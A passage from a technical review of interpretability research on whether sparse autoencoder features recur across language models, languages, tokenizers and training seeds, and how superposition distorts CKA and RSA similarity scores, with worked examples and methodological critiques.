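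Other pairs of models matched less closely. Mamba's features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their matches in Pythia, which the team attributes to Mamba's larger share of simple features. For RWKV-169M, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, the averages were 0.61 when matching Pythia's features to RWKV's and 0.49 when matching RWKV's to Pythia's. There was no retraining baseline for RWKV, so it is unclear whether the architecture or its SAEs caused the drop.

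The averages also depend on how complex the features are. Features that GPT-4o rated as simpler tended to have closer partners. Those with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token, while most of those below 0.2 had no discernible meaning. In between, two features could share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. One Pythia feature responded to kinds of intellectual works, while its partner responded to long words connected with books, videos and events. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. They could only subtract each feature's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba, and the difference was less than 0.05 for over 60% of features.

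These results concern individual features and do not establish that the feature spaces match. The team did not compare decoder vectors, and in Lan and colleagues' study, well-correlated pairs did not always have a similar geometry. The search also covered every Mamba layer. It usually found partners at a similar relative depth (layer 4 of Pythia matched roughly layer 8 of Mamba), but features from one Pythia layer can still have partners in several Mamba layers. The partners' decoder vectors then belong to different spaces, so they do not form a single matrix to compare. Testing the geometry would require restricting the search to one layer at a time and then running SVCCA or RSA on the pairs.

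### Models trained on different languages

*Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes a harder test, which is to train SAEs on the Goldfish models, small language models each trained on a single language, and check whether features match across languages. The three-page paper describes a method and expected results but reports no measurements, so it is not yet evidence that monolingual models share features.

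Zhou and Salhan plan to run translations of the same sentences through two models and record one value per feature per sentence. An algorithm would then find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total correlation. They would call a group of matched features universal if it covered a large enough share of the languages, possibly 50%, 75% or 90%. They expect to find features for punctuation, numerals and structural delimiters in every model.

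Only one of the study's three baselines would estimate the score expected by chance. Shuffling the order of the features before matching changes nothing, because the algorithm finds the same pairs again. Matching a model with a shuffled copy of itself gives a perfect score. Shuffling the sentences breaks the correspondence, so such a study needs that baseline.

Measurements followed in August 2026, but without SAEs. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared the hidden states of Goldfish models for nine languages, which makes 36 pairs. They sampled the training text and found that at most 0.1% of lines in the other eight languages were English. The table gives the average linear CKA at the last layer:

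| What each row stands for | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence, averaged over its tokens | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| A sentence, with more weight on later tokens | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| A word and its translation | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Languages with similar syntax matched better, and similarity rose with the amount of training text. Five models of about a billion parameters, from different research groups and in different languages, had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

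Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation from one model's sentence vectors to another's. On held-out sentences, the vector nearest to the rotated one belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. A more flexible linear map reproduced the vectors more accurately but gave the correct translation less often (81%).

They also tested whether the second model could use the rotated vectors. For example, they copied the English model's activations at the word "France" in a prompt about the country's capital, rotated them, and inserted them into the German model at the name of another country. The inserted country's capital became more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when they inserted the German model's own activations for that country and about half when they inserted random vectors. Across five target languages, the rotated activations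 succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. The paper describes the intervention as flipping the prediction, but the score counts any rise in the capital's probability, even if the model would still give a different answer.

These are good reasons to expect some shared structure among SAE features too, since if one model's activations were a rotation of another's, the same rotation would turn an SAE for one into an SAE for the other. But the rotation is only approximate. Between English and French, 73% of the error left after rotation lies outside the French model's 50 main directions. An SAE can have many features in those smaller directions, and these may not match between the models.

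### Inputs that do not line up

Models with different tokenizers split the same text into different tokens, so their features can't be correlated token by token. For example, one tokenizer may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9", which shifts the later tokens by one position.

Lan and colleagues, Son and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all avoided the problem of matching tokens between different tokenizers by choosing models that share one. This let them keep every token, but models that share a tokenizer tend to be related. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia and Mamba, which were both trained on the Pile, so their results cannot show whether similarities between the models' features come from the shared data or from a general tendency of language models.

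Two models that share a tokenizer may still process the same token at different positions. Wang and colleagues observed that when Mamba continues a repeated sequence, it combines a token with the one before it at the next position, rather than at the token's own. They saw this in Mamba's internal state, not in SAE features, but if some features also fire one token late, a correlation at matching positions will miss them.

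Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, align the text itself. Their algorithm compares the next token from each model and, if the two differ, extends the shorter piece of text until both match. It then keeps only the activation at the last token of each piece. For "1989", this pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9", after the second model has processed "198". The method aligned over 99% of 1,000 texts for each of two pairs of models. Most failures involved chats with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. When alignment fails, the method discards the rest of that text.

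Successful alignments can distort the comparison too. A feature that fires on "198" disappears from the table, and a feature for the digit 9 may fire in one model but not the other. Numbers, rare words and code are probably affected most because tokenizers often split them.

Averaging activations over sentences removes the need to match token boundaries but loses the position of each activation. Suppose that, of four sentences with five tokens each, only the first two contain "king" and "queen", once each. A feature for "king" in one model and a feature for "queen" in another never fire on the same token, so their correlation over tokens is −0.11. Their correlation over sentences is 1, because both fire once in each of the first two sentences. Pairing by sentence could therefore match features that merely share a topic. The higher CKA for sentences in Zhou and colleagues' results may partly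 reflect this loss of detail, although the shuffled scores are also higher, which suggests some bias from having fewer rows.

Comparisons across languages also require translated inputs. Zhou and colleagues used an automatic tool to match corresponding words in each sentence pair, then averaged over the tokens within each word. This is closer to the scale at which SAE features fire, but it excludes words without a clear counterpart. Word order also matters, because these models process text from left to right. A German verb at the end of a clause comes after information that the English model has not yet processed when it reaches the corresponding verb.

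Translation leaves some material almost unchanged, such as digits, names and punctuation. If these account for most of the matches, the result is weak evidence for shared grammar or abstract concepts. Parallel text is also scarce. The team had about 5,000 sentence pairs per language pair for fitting and testing its maps, which is too few to characterise features that fire once in tens of thousands of sentences.

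### Comparisons across model families in 2026

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended the text-matching method to four models with different tokenizers: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with about a billion parameters. They mainly studied a dictionary trained on all four at once, but as a control they also trained separate SAEs, then matched each feature to its most correlated partner. Features in the joint dictionary correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those in the separate SAEs. The joint dictionary's median correlation was 0.785, which implies roughly 0.44 for the separate SAEs.

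The 0.44 from Ognev and colleagues is well below Wang and colleagues' average of 0.68. But Wang and colleagues searched every layer for a partner, while Ognev and colleagues used one layer per model, and their models also differ in tokenizer and training data. The control does not compare SAEs retrained on a single model, so it is unclear from the 0.44 how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

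Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared model families less directly. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70m SAEs to predict which features would reappear after retraining from another seed, using statistics such as how close a feature's decoder vector is to its nearest neighbours. When they applied it to SAEs on GPT-2 small, it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 77% of the time, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on GPT-2 itself. They had to rescale the statistics for GPT-2 to get this result. With Pythia's scaling, the figure was 41%, worse than guessing. The kinds of features that are stable are therefore partly similar in the two families, but the test does not match individual features between them.

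Public SAEs also complicate comparisons between model families because different groups train them differently. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that features for a single token are 46 times rarer in Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama, than in Gemma Scope, its counterpart for Gemma, at a similar model size. Features from different SAE families also behaved differently on the same base model. Single-token features usually have the closest matches in other models, so their rarity in Llama Scope could lower the average correlation between Llama and Gemma features even if the two models represented those tokens in the same way.

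## Autoencoders retrained on one model: different features, recurring subspaces

The retraining tests by Lan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues suggested that SAEs themselves cause much of the mismatch between models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) counted the individual features that SAEs share when only the random seed differs. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

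### Counting shared features

Paulo and Belrose match features twice, once by their decoder vectors and once by their encoder vectors, which determine when the features fire. Each time, they use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They call a feature shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. On a smaller SAE, with 32,768 features on an MLP block of Pythia-160m, 42% of features were shared. The cosines form a high cluster and a low one, so most features have either a close counterpart or none. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead gives almost the same count.

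Some of the features without a counterpart are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict where it fired with 87% accuracy from a short description. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. Training more SAEs finds counterparts for some of these features, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

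Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space, rather than giving a complete list of the features a model truly uses. They attribute this to the training loss having many local optima, with the seed determining which one training reaches.

They also mention that DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. SAEs with the same dimensions may therefore have started as identical networks, which could have raised Lan and colleagues' scores for Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version.

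### Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2

Two runs cannot distinguish a feature that returns half the time from one that always returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each has 16,384 features and lets 64 of them fire per token. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order. The team took one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for matches to each of its features, counting any decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7:

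reappearance probability = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

Matches at the 0.7 threshold are unlikely to be due to chance. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated a whole Pythia-70m dictionary, which preserves its internal geometry, none of its features matched any in the other dictionary.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but it varied widely between features. About half returned in at least 95% of the runs, which the team calls stable, and about a tenth, the unstable features, returned in at most 5%. If every feature had the same 0.75 chance of returning, nearly all of them would return in 60 to 82 of the 95 runs. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%, probably because the dictionaries are smaller and the rule ignores the encoder vectors.

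Unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction. The team set randomly chosen features to zero, removing four unstable features for every stable one, which more than compensated for the unstable ones firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable features still did far more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. A typical unstable feature fires on words that start with "Tro", while a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar phrases.

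The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds, although many explanations still scored well, in line with what Heap and colleagues had found. If SAEs trained on one random transformer learn different decoder vectors, SAEs trained on two different random transformers probably would too. That makes it less likely that Lan and colleagues' method would find similar geometry in untrained models, though nobody has run the comparison.

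### Why a plane has no unique set of features

Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features come from basis ambiguity, meaning that the SAEs represent the same region of activation space but divide it into different directions.

Suppose a model uses a whole plane, and an SAE covers it with three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart. Any point in the plane is a sum of non-negative multiples of at most two of them. Rotating all three vectors by 60 degrees gives another SAE that covers the plane equally well. Each new vector is 60 degrees from the nearest original vectors, a cosine of 0.5, so no features count as shared under the matching rule.

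To check that this can happen in training, the team built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features chosen at random, so on average 1.6 came from the plane. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly every time. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the spans of the corresponding decoder vectors were much more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

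This happens because the SAE receives only the sum of the active features. Those from the plane add up to one point in that plane, which takes two numbers to describe, and many pairs of directions can produce it. But if the SAE gets one of the 80 unrelated directions wrong, it leaves an error that no other feature can easily cancel.

The data still contain some information about the original 20 directions. When only one unstable feature is active, adding its contribution to the reconstruction error gives roughly the true vector. Clustering these vectors partly recovered the 20 directions. This requires knowing the number of directions in advance, so it is a diagnostic and not a way to train SAEs.

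### How much subspace overlap to expect by chance

For GPT-2 itself, the team measured how widely each group of decoder vectors spreads, using the effective rank. Take the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of the matrix of decoder vectors and divide each by their sum:

pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp[−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)]

A set of vectors with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, while one with singular values of 3 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.75, because its vectors mostly lie along one direction. In sets of equal size, the effective rank of the unstable features was 0.65 times the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, or 0.59 times with a stricter cut-off of 1%. For the stable features, it was 0.80 to 0.81 times.

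The stable features are therefore about as spread out as random vectors. By the standard formula for random matrices, 768 random directions in 768 dimensions have an effective rank of about 0.80 times the dimension. The unstable features are more concentrated but still spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 dimensions, whereas the ambiguous features in the synthetic model shared only two dimensions out of 32.

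The team then asked whether different seeds use the same subspace. They took the top r singular directions of one SAE's unstable features and projected another SAE's unstable features onto them. The score is the share of squared length that survives:

cross-seed share = ‖P X‖² / ‖X‖²

Here X holds the second SAE's unstable decoder vectors as columns, and P projects onto the r directions from the first SAE. The first SAE's directions accurately approximated the second's features, and the team concludes that unstable features lie in reproducible subspaces.

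At such a high rank, chance alone produces a lot of overlap. As with principal angles, the chance level is the subspace's share of the dimensions, r/768, which is 0.65 for 498 dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size must also share at least 228 dimensions, because 498 + 498 − 768 = 228. The curve is therefore informative mainly at small r, where little overlap is expected by chance. The team reports a random baseline for the synthetic model but not for GPT-2.

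Even r/768 is too easy a baseline, because GPT-2's activations vary more in some directions than in others. Any SAE trained on them will favour those directions, so some overlap would occur even if the features were arbitrary. A harder baseline would use SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. Li (2026) trained such SAEs as a control for vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, and the same could be done for GPT-2.

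A further experiment partly avoids the problem. The team trained a linear classifier to pick out one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors. The classifier did almost as well on another SAE, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 0.67 to 0.73. If a tenth of the features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score only 0.18. So unstable features tend to lie in the same part of the space in different runs. However, a linear classifier uses only one direction, so the result is little evidence about the several hundred others.

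Gerasimov and colleagues say that basis ambiguity can produce unstable features, but they do not claim that it produces all of them. They also say that the exact groups depend on where they set the thresholds. Their claim about subspaces concerns only a tenth of the dictionary in their main setting.

### Agreement on one concept at a time

An effective rank of several hundred would make more sense if the unstable features came from many small ambiguous regions instead of one big one. For example, two hundred separate planes could span 400 dimensions. Testing this requires comparing SAEs within a single region.

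In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study manifolds, or curved shapes of low dimension, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the activations for days of the week form a circle, and those for temperatures form a line. SAEs tend to cover such a shape with many features that each respond to part of it. On the manifold for years, some features fire on years with a particular final digit, while others carry information about the decade. Since a circle can be divided up in many ways, Bhalla and colleagues expect different training runs to produce different and equally valid features.

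One study compared SAEs trained on the same model using optimal transport, which finds the smallest total change that turns one set of features into another. The SAEs' decoder vectors agreed weakly, and their activations on ordinary text agreed only slightly better. On inputs from a single manifold, however, their activations agreed strongly. The SAEs also differed in architecture, so the weak agreement can't be attributed to the random seed alone.

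The strong agreement is partly expected, because the circle of weekdays is in the activations and any SAE that reconstructs them well must preserve it. Restricting the inputs to sentences about weekdays also leaves little else for the features to respond to. It would help to know how well an SAE with random decoder vectors agrees with the others on the same inputs. Still, the result fits basis ambiguity better than the idea that unstable features are noise.

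### The sparsity penalty and the amount of data

Basis ambiguity depends on both the model and the training objective. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a sparsity penalty repeat more of their features when retrained than TopK SAEs do. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, in a comparison that included JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
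|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At nearly equal reconstruction quality, the ReLU SAE has about a ninth as many unstable features as the TopK SAE with 32 active features, but it uses almost three times as many active features. The ReLU SAE's penalty helps because it can be lower for one solution than for another that reconstructs equally well. TopK limits only how many features fire, so it does not favor either solution if both stay within the limit.

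Features can recur across training runs without being the concepts the model uses. Principal component analysis gives the same directions on every run, but few people would call those directions the model's concepts. A training penalty may likewise make every run produce the same arbitrary features.

The unstable share also varies a lot between models and layers. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The highest figure, 47%, came from SAEs with 65,536 features at layer 7 of Pythia-160m.

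More training reduces instability, but only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell, then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the seed. Using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, they compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a variant of TopK, 2% of features matched after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. In two of three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same weights. If they did, SAEs that start from the same weights can still learn different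 features.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on more and more data converge to the same features. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is false when SAEs can divide a plane in several equally good ways. Extra data can correct errors due to a small sample, but SAEs can still learn different features if several solutions remain equally good. This would explain a plateau above zero.

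### When the most important features return least

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues. It ranks features by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

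The cause is a single direction, the first principal component, which accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the ten models studied because a few of their activations are enormous. An SAE can reconstruct that component with one feature or with several that partly point along it. For example, a feature with decoder vector (1, 0) can reconstruct the model activation (6, 0) with a feature activation of 6. The pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it, with a feature activation of 5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't favor any of these solutions as long as enough features are available, so different seeds arrive at different ones.

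The same example shows why these features look important. Removing one of the pair leaves (3, 4) or (3, −4), which halves the part along the axis and adds a sideways error of 4. Delisle and Tan separated these two effects in four models and found that removing the sideways part alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing a feature.

A penalty on the size of the activations favours the single feature, because its total activation is 6, compared with 10 for the pair. Adding this penalty to GPT-2's SAEs raised the share of matches among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the first principal component before training raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Neither Gemma 2 model had the problem.

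The two studies can both be right. In Delisle and Tan's data, one direction holds 97% of GPT-2's variance, and their SAEs explain 99.6% of the total. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explain only 89%, which would be surprisingly low if one easily reconstructed direction dominated their data. The two studies may have sampled tokens differently, since the enormous activations often occur at the first token of a text. The features responsible also make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Removing the component left the overall share of matched features between 44% and 68%, so most seed dependence has some other cause.

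### Predicting which features return

Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run. On Pythia-70m, the best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowding ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone and 87% for all six statistics together.

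Crowded features were more stable across runs than isolated ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. They had reasoned that every run would easily find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for directions to rotate. The simplest version of basis ambiguity makes the same prediction, so the result is some evidence against it. But the crowding measure counts only the ten nearest neighbours, so it might miss ambiguous features spread thinly over a region of many dimensions.

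Lim and colleagues also tested whether crowded features match merely because some vector in a shared subspace is always nearby. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-closest vector was at most 0.03. The matches therefore seem to be real counterparts, but this check covers only stable features and cannot show where the unstable ones come from.

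### When two features count as the same

All these counts depend on how a match is defined. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity can give opposite results. Even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, two features can have identical decoder vectors but never fire together, or perpendicular decoder vectors but always fire together.

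They propose matching features by degree, again with optimal transport. Each feature gets a weight equal to its average squared activation, and the method distributes that weight among features of the other SAE that fire on the same inputs. In one pair of SAEs on a tiny story-writing model, two features both responded mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's weight. The second feature therefore covers more than the first, which a yes-or-no rule would not show.

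The method also shows which features account for the discrepancy between seeds. In GPT-2, Pythia-160m and a larger story model, the weakest features, with 10% of the total weight, accounted for 28% to 40% of the discrepancy. The strongest features, with half of the weight, accounted for 16% to 29%. This result, which is based on activations instead of decoder vectors, agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features contribute little.

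Li's test is more demanding because it requires matched features to have similar effects on the model. Li removed a feature from a vision model, separately removed the matching feature found by another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the output. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder vectors.

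Li's formula for the effect at the layer itself also shows how lenient a cosine of 0.7 is. If c is the cosine between two decoder vectors, ρ the cosine between their activations and r the ratio of their activation sizes, the squared error relative to the first feature's contribution is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

The smallest possible value is 1 − (cρ)², reached at r = cρ. For c = 0.7, this is 0.51 even if the two features fire in perfect proportion, well above Li's tolerance of 0.25. Staying within that tolerance requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Many matched pairs have a c well above 0.7, but most of these studies still count pairs near that threshold as one feature, even though each feature reproduces at most half of the other's contribution.

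## Whether autoencoder features reveal similarity that raw activations hide

The seed experiments make SAE features look unreliable for comparing models. Raw activations do not depend on a second training run, but if two models hold the same features in superposition and give them different overlapping directions, RSA and linear CKA will score the models as different. Several teams have therefore tested, mostly on image models, whether SAE features reveal similarity that raw activations hide.

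### How the arrangement of features enters the score

Suppose that a model's activation y is a weighted sum of feature directions:

y = Az

Here z lists the values of n features for one input. The matrix A has m rows, one for each coordinate of the model, and n columns, one for each feature. If an SAE learned exactly these features, its decoder vectors would be the columns of A. Two models that represent the same features have the same z for every input, but each has its own matrix, A₁ or A₂.

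Linear CKA compares the inner products between inputs. For inputs i and j, the first model's inner product is

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀG₁zⱼ, where G₁ = A₁ᵀA₁

G₁ is a Gram matrix with one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal contains the squared length of each feature's direction, and each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two features' directions. When there are more features than dimensions, some off-diagonal entries must be nonzero.

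Now let Z hold the features of d inputs, one input per column. The numerator of CKA multiplies the two models' inner products for every pair of inputs and adds the results. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, that numerator is

tr(ZᵀG₁Z ZᵀG₂Z) = tr(G₁ZZᵀG₂ZZᵀ)

If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, then ZZᵀ approaches d times the identity matrix as the number of inputs grows. The numerator becomes d² tr(G₁G₂). The same step applies to the denominator, and d² cancels:

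CKA → tr(G₁G₂) / √[tr(G₁²) × tr(G₂²)]

This limit is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. A 2026 study derives it and shows that RSA has the same limit when RSA compares inner products using Pearson's correlation. The score therefore depends on both which features a model has and how it arranges them.

A small example has three features that are rarely active together, in models with two dimensions:

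| Model | "rain" | "music" | "money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | absent |

Models 1 and 2 represent the same three features, and a ReLU can read each feature correctly when it is active alone. Their Gram matrices have the same diagonal, but the −1 is in the entry for rain and music in model 1 and in the entry for rain and money in model 2. The cosine between the two matrices is 3/5, or 0.60. Model 3 has no feature for money, and the cosine between its Gram matrix and model 1's is 2/√(5 × 2), or 0.63. By this measure, model 1 is more similar to model 3, which lacks a feature, than to model 2, which has all three.

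### Features in random directions

The effect is easiest to calculate when each model places its features independently, with random Gaussian numbers in A. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is then about m, and the other entries have a typical size of √m. The diagonals of the two models agree. The other entries are unrelated, so their products average zero, but they still add to the length of each matrix. The numerator is nm² and the denominator nm(m + n + 1), which gives

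expected CKA ≈ m / (m + n + 1)

For 1,000 shared features, CKA is 0.09 in 100 dimensions and 0.33 in 500. It reaches only 0.50 in 1,000 dimensions, where every feature fits without superposition. Part of the drop therefore comes from random directions not being perpendicular, which lowers CKA even when an invertible linear map connects the two models.

Such maps don't affect how well linear regression fits, so regression separates the two effects. Each of the first model's m coordinates is a combination of the n features. If a coordinate in the second model is a random combination of the same features, its projection onto the space spanned by the first model's m combinations has, on average, m/n of its squared length. With 1,000 features, regression from one model to the other should therefore explain about 10% of the variance in 100 dimensions, 50% in 500 and all of it in 1,000. Any unexplained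 variance is due to superposition.

The formula for CKA is the same as Murphy and colleagues' approximation for the chance score of two random matrices with n rows and m columns. They match because the cosine between Gram matrices is the CKA (without centring) of the feature directions, with one row per feature. Under these assumptions, comparing activations amounts to comparing perfectly paired decoder vectors.

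This connects the theory to analogous feature universality, the hypothesis that Lan and colleagues tested. Rotating all of a model's feature directions leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so if two models arranged their features identically up to rotation, the score would be 1 no matter how many features they represented in superposition. Superposition hides similarity only to the extent that models arrange shared features differently. The theory treats that difference as a distortion, but Lan and colleagues wanted to measure it.

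The available results for language models lie between the two extremes. Lan and colleagues' RSA scores for Gemma 2 were well above chance but far from 1, and Zhou and colleagues' monolingual models reached a CKA of 0.70 on translated sentences. If all features had equal variance, independent arrangements of many more features than dimensions could not produce a CKA that high. But real features differ in variance, so a few high-variance features arranged similarly in both models could account for most of a high CKA.

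### Sharing fewer features and scoring higher

The order of scores can also reverse when models compress their features to different degrees. Suppose that each model has n features, that the two share a fraction u of them, and that the models have m₁ and m₂ dimensions. With random directions, the expected score is

CKA ≈ u × √[m₁/(m₁ + n + 1) × m₂/(m₂ + n + 1)]

The 2026 study simulated this case with 1,000 features per model and an overlap between 70% and 100%. The first model always had three times k ln(n/k) dimensions, where k is the number of features active at once, while the second had between one and three times that number. The expression comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, and gives the order of magnitude of the number of random measurements required.

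With 50 active features, k ln(n/k) is about 150, so the first model has 450 dimensions. By the formula, a second model with all the same features in 150 dimensions scores 0.20 against it, while a model with 450 dimensions that shares only 700 of its features scores 0.22.

Compressed sensing theory does not specify a constant factor, so 150 dimensions may be too few to recover the features. The low score would then reflect a real loss of information. If the second model has 300 dimensions instead, its score rises to 0.27, and a model with 450 dimensions must share about 90% of the features to score higher, at 0.28. The reversal still occurs, but only with a smaller difference in content. Using more inputs or comparing with shuffled data would not remove the reversal, because both correct for a different bias.

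The study also offers an explanation for Huh and colleagues' report that larger models look more alike. If two models share 10,000 features, widening both from 1,024 to 8,192 dimensions raises their expected CKA from 0.09 to 0.45 without adding any shared features.

That explanation holds only if larger models compress their features less, which is doubtful. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, while its residual stream is only about eight times as wide. Neurons are not features, but if the number of active features grows roughly with the number of neurons needed, the larger model has to fit more active features into each dimension.

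### Recovering features in simulations

For its main simulations, the study gave 1,000 features random values for each of 16,384 inputs, kept only the largest few values per input and multiplied the result by each of two random matrices. It varied the number of active features from 2 to 64 and repeated each setting 200 times. Scores for RSA, linear CKA and regression all fell as the number of dimensions shrank. The formula implies low CKA scores in every setting, with a score of 0.47 even at the largest number of dimensions, 880, with 64 active features.

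The study then trained SAEs to undo the compression, on data with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active. In one version, the SAE was trained using the true feature values. The codes it recovered for the two systems had a similarity close to 1 as long as the number of dimensions stayed above the compressed-sensing level, even where the raw activations had low similarity. The raw activations therefore still contained the shared information.

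Ordinary SAEs are trained without access to the true features. The study therefore trained separate TopK SAEs on the two sets of activations and used linear regression to predict one SAE's codes from the other's, which avoids pairing features. The resulting score was well above the score for raw activations and, where recovery was possible, near the score for the true features.

These SAEs had advantages that SAEs on language models lack. Their dictionary size and number of active features matched the true values, and the artificial features varied independently. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the features that SAEs failed to recover consistently were a group of 20 in a single plane, and the simulations here contain no such group.

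### The test on DINO and CLIP

The study's test on real networks used two image models: DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The study collected activations from many layers of both models on 50,000 photographs. For each pair of layers, it trained two SAEs with a shared code, then compared two linear regressions. The first predicted one layer's activations from the other layer's activations, and the second predicted them from the other layer's sparse code. The sparse code gave better predictions for most pairs.

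The study scored the regressions on 10,000 held-out photographs. Scores on the training data could have favored the code, because it has twice as many dimensions as the activations and a regression with more inputs can fit its training data better.

The joint training is a bigger problem. The loss requires the code from each layer to reconstruct the activations of both:

loss = sum of the errors ‖yᵢ − Dᵢ TopK(Eⱼyⱼ)‖², over i and j = 1, 2

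When i and j differ, this trains the first layer's code to predict the second layer's activations through a linear decoder. The test then measures how well a linear map from that code predicts those activations, which is close to what the code was trained to do.

The regression from the code is also nonlinear in the activations, because TopK sets most of the code's entries to zero, while the regression from raw activations is linear. A small nonlinear network trained to predict one layer from another will often do better than a linear map, with or without superposition. It would help to repeat the test with separately trained SAEs, and with a jointly trained network of the same size whose hidden layer is not sparse.

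A second version of the test replaced the target activations with their SAE reconstructions, which are in superposition by construction. The sparse code did better in this version too. This confirms that the method responds to superposition when it is present, but it does not show that the original activations are in superposition.

The number of comparisons is also misleading. The study counts 630 pairs, which is the number of ways to pair 36 layer outputs, 24 from CLIP and 12 from DINO. If these are the pairs it counted, 342 of them compare two layers of the same network and so don't measure similarity between models.

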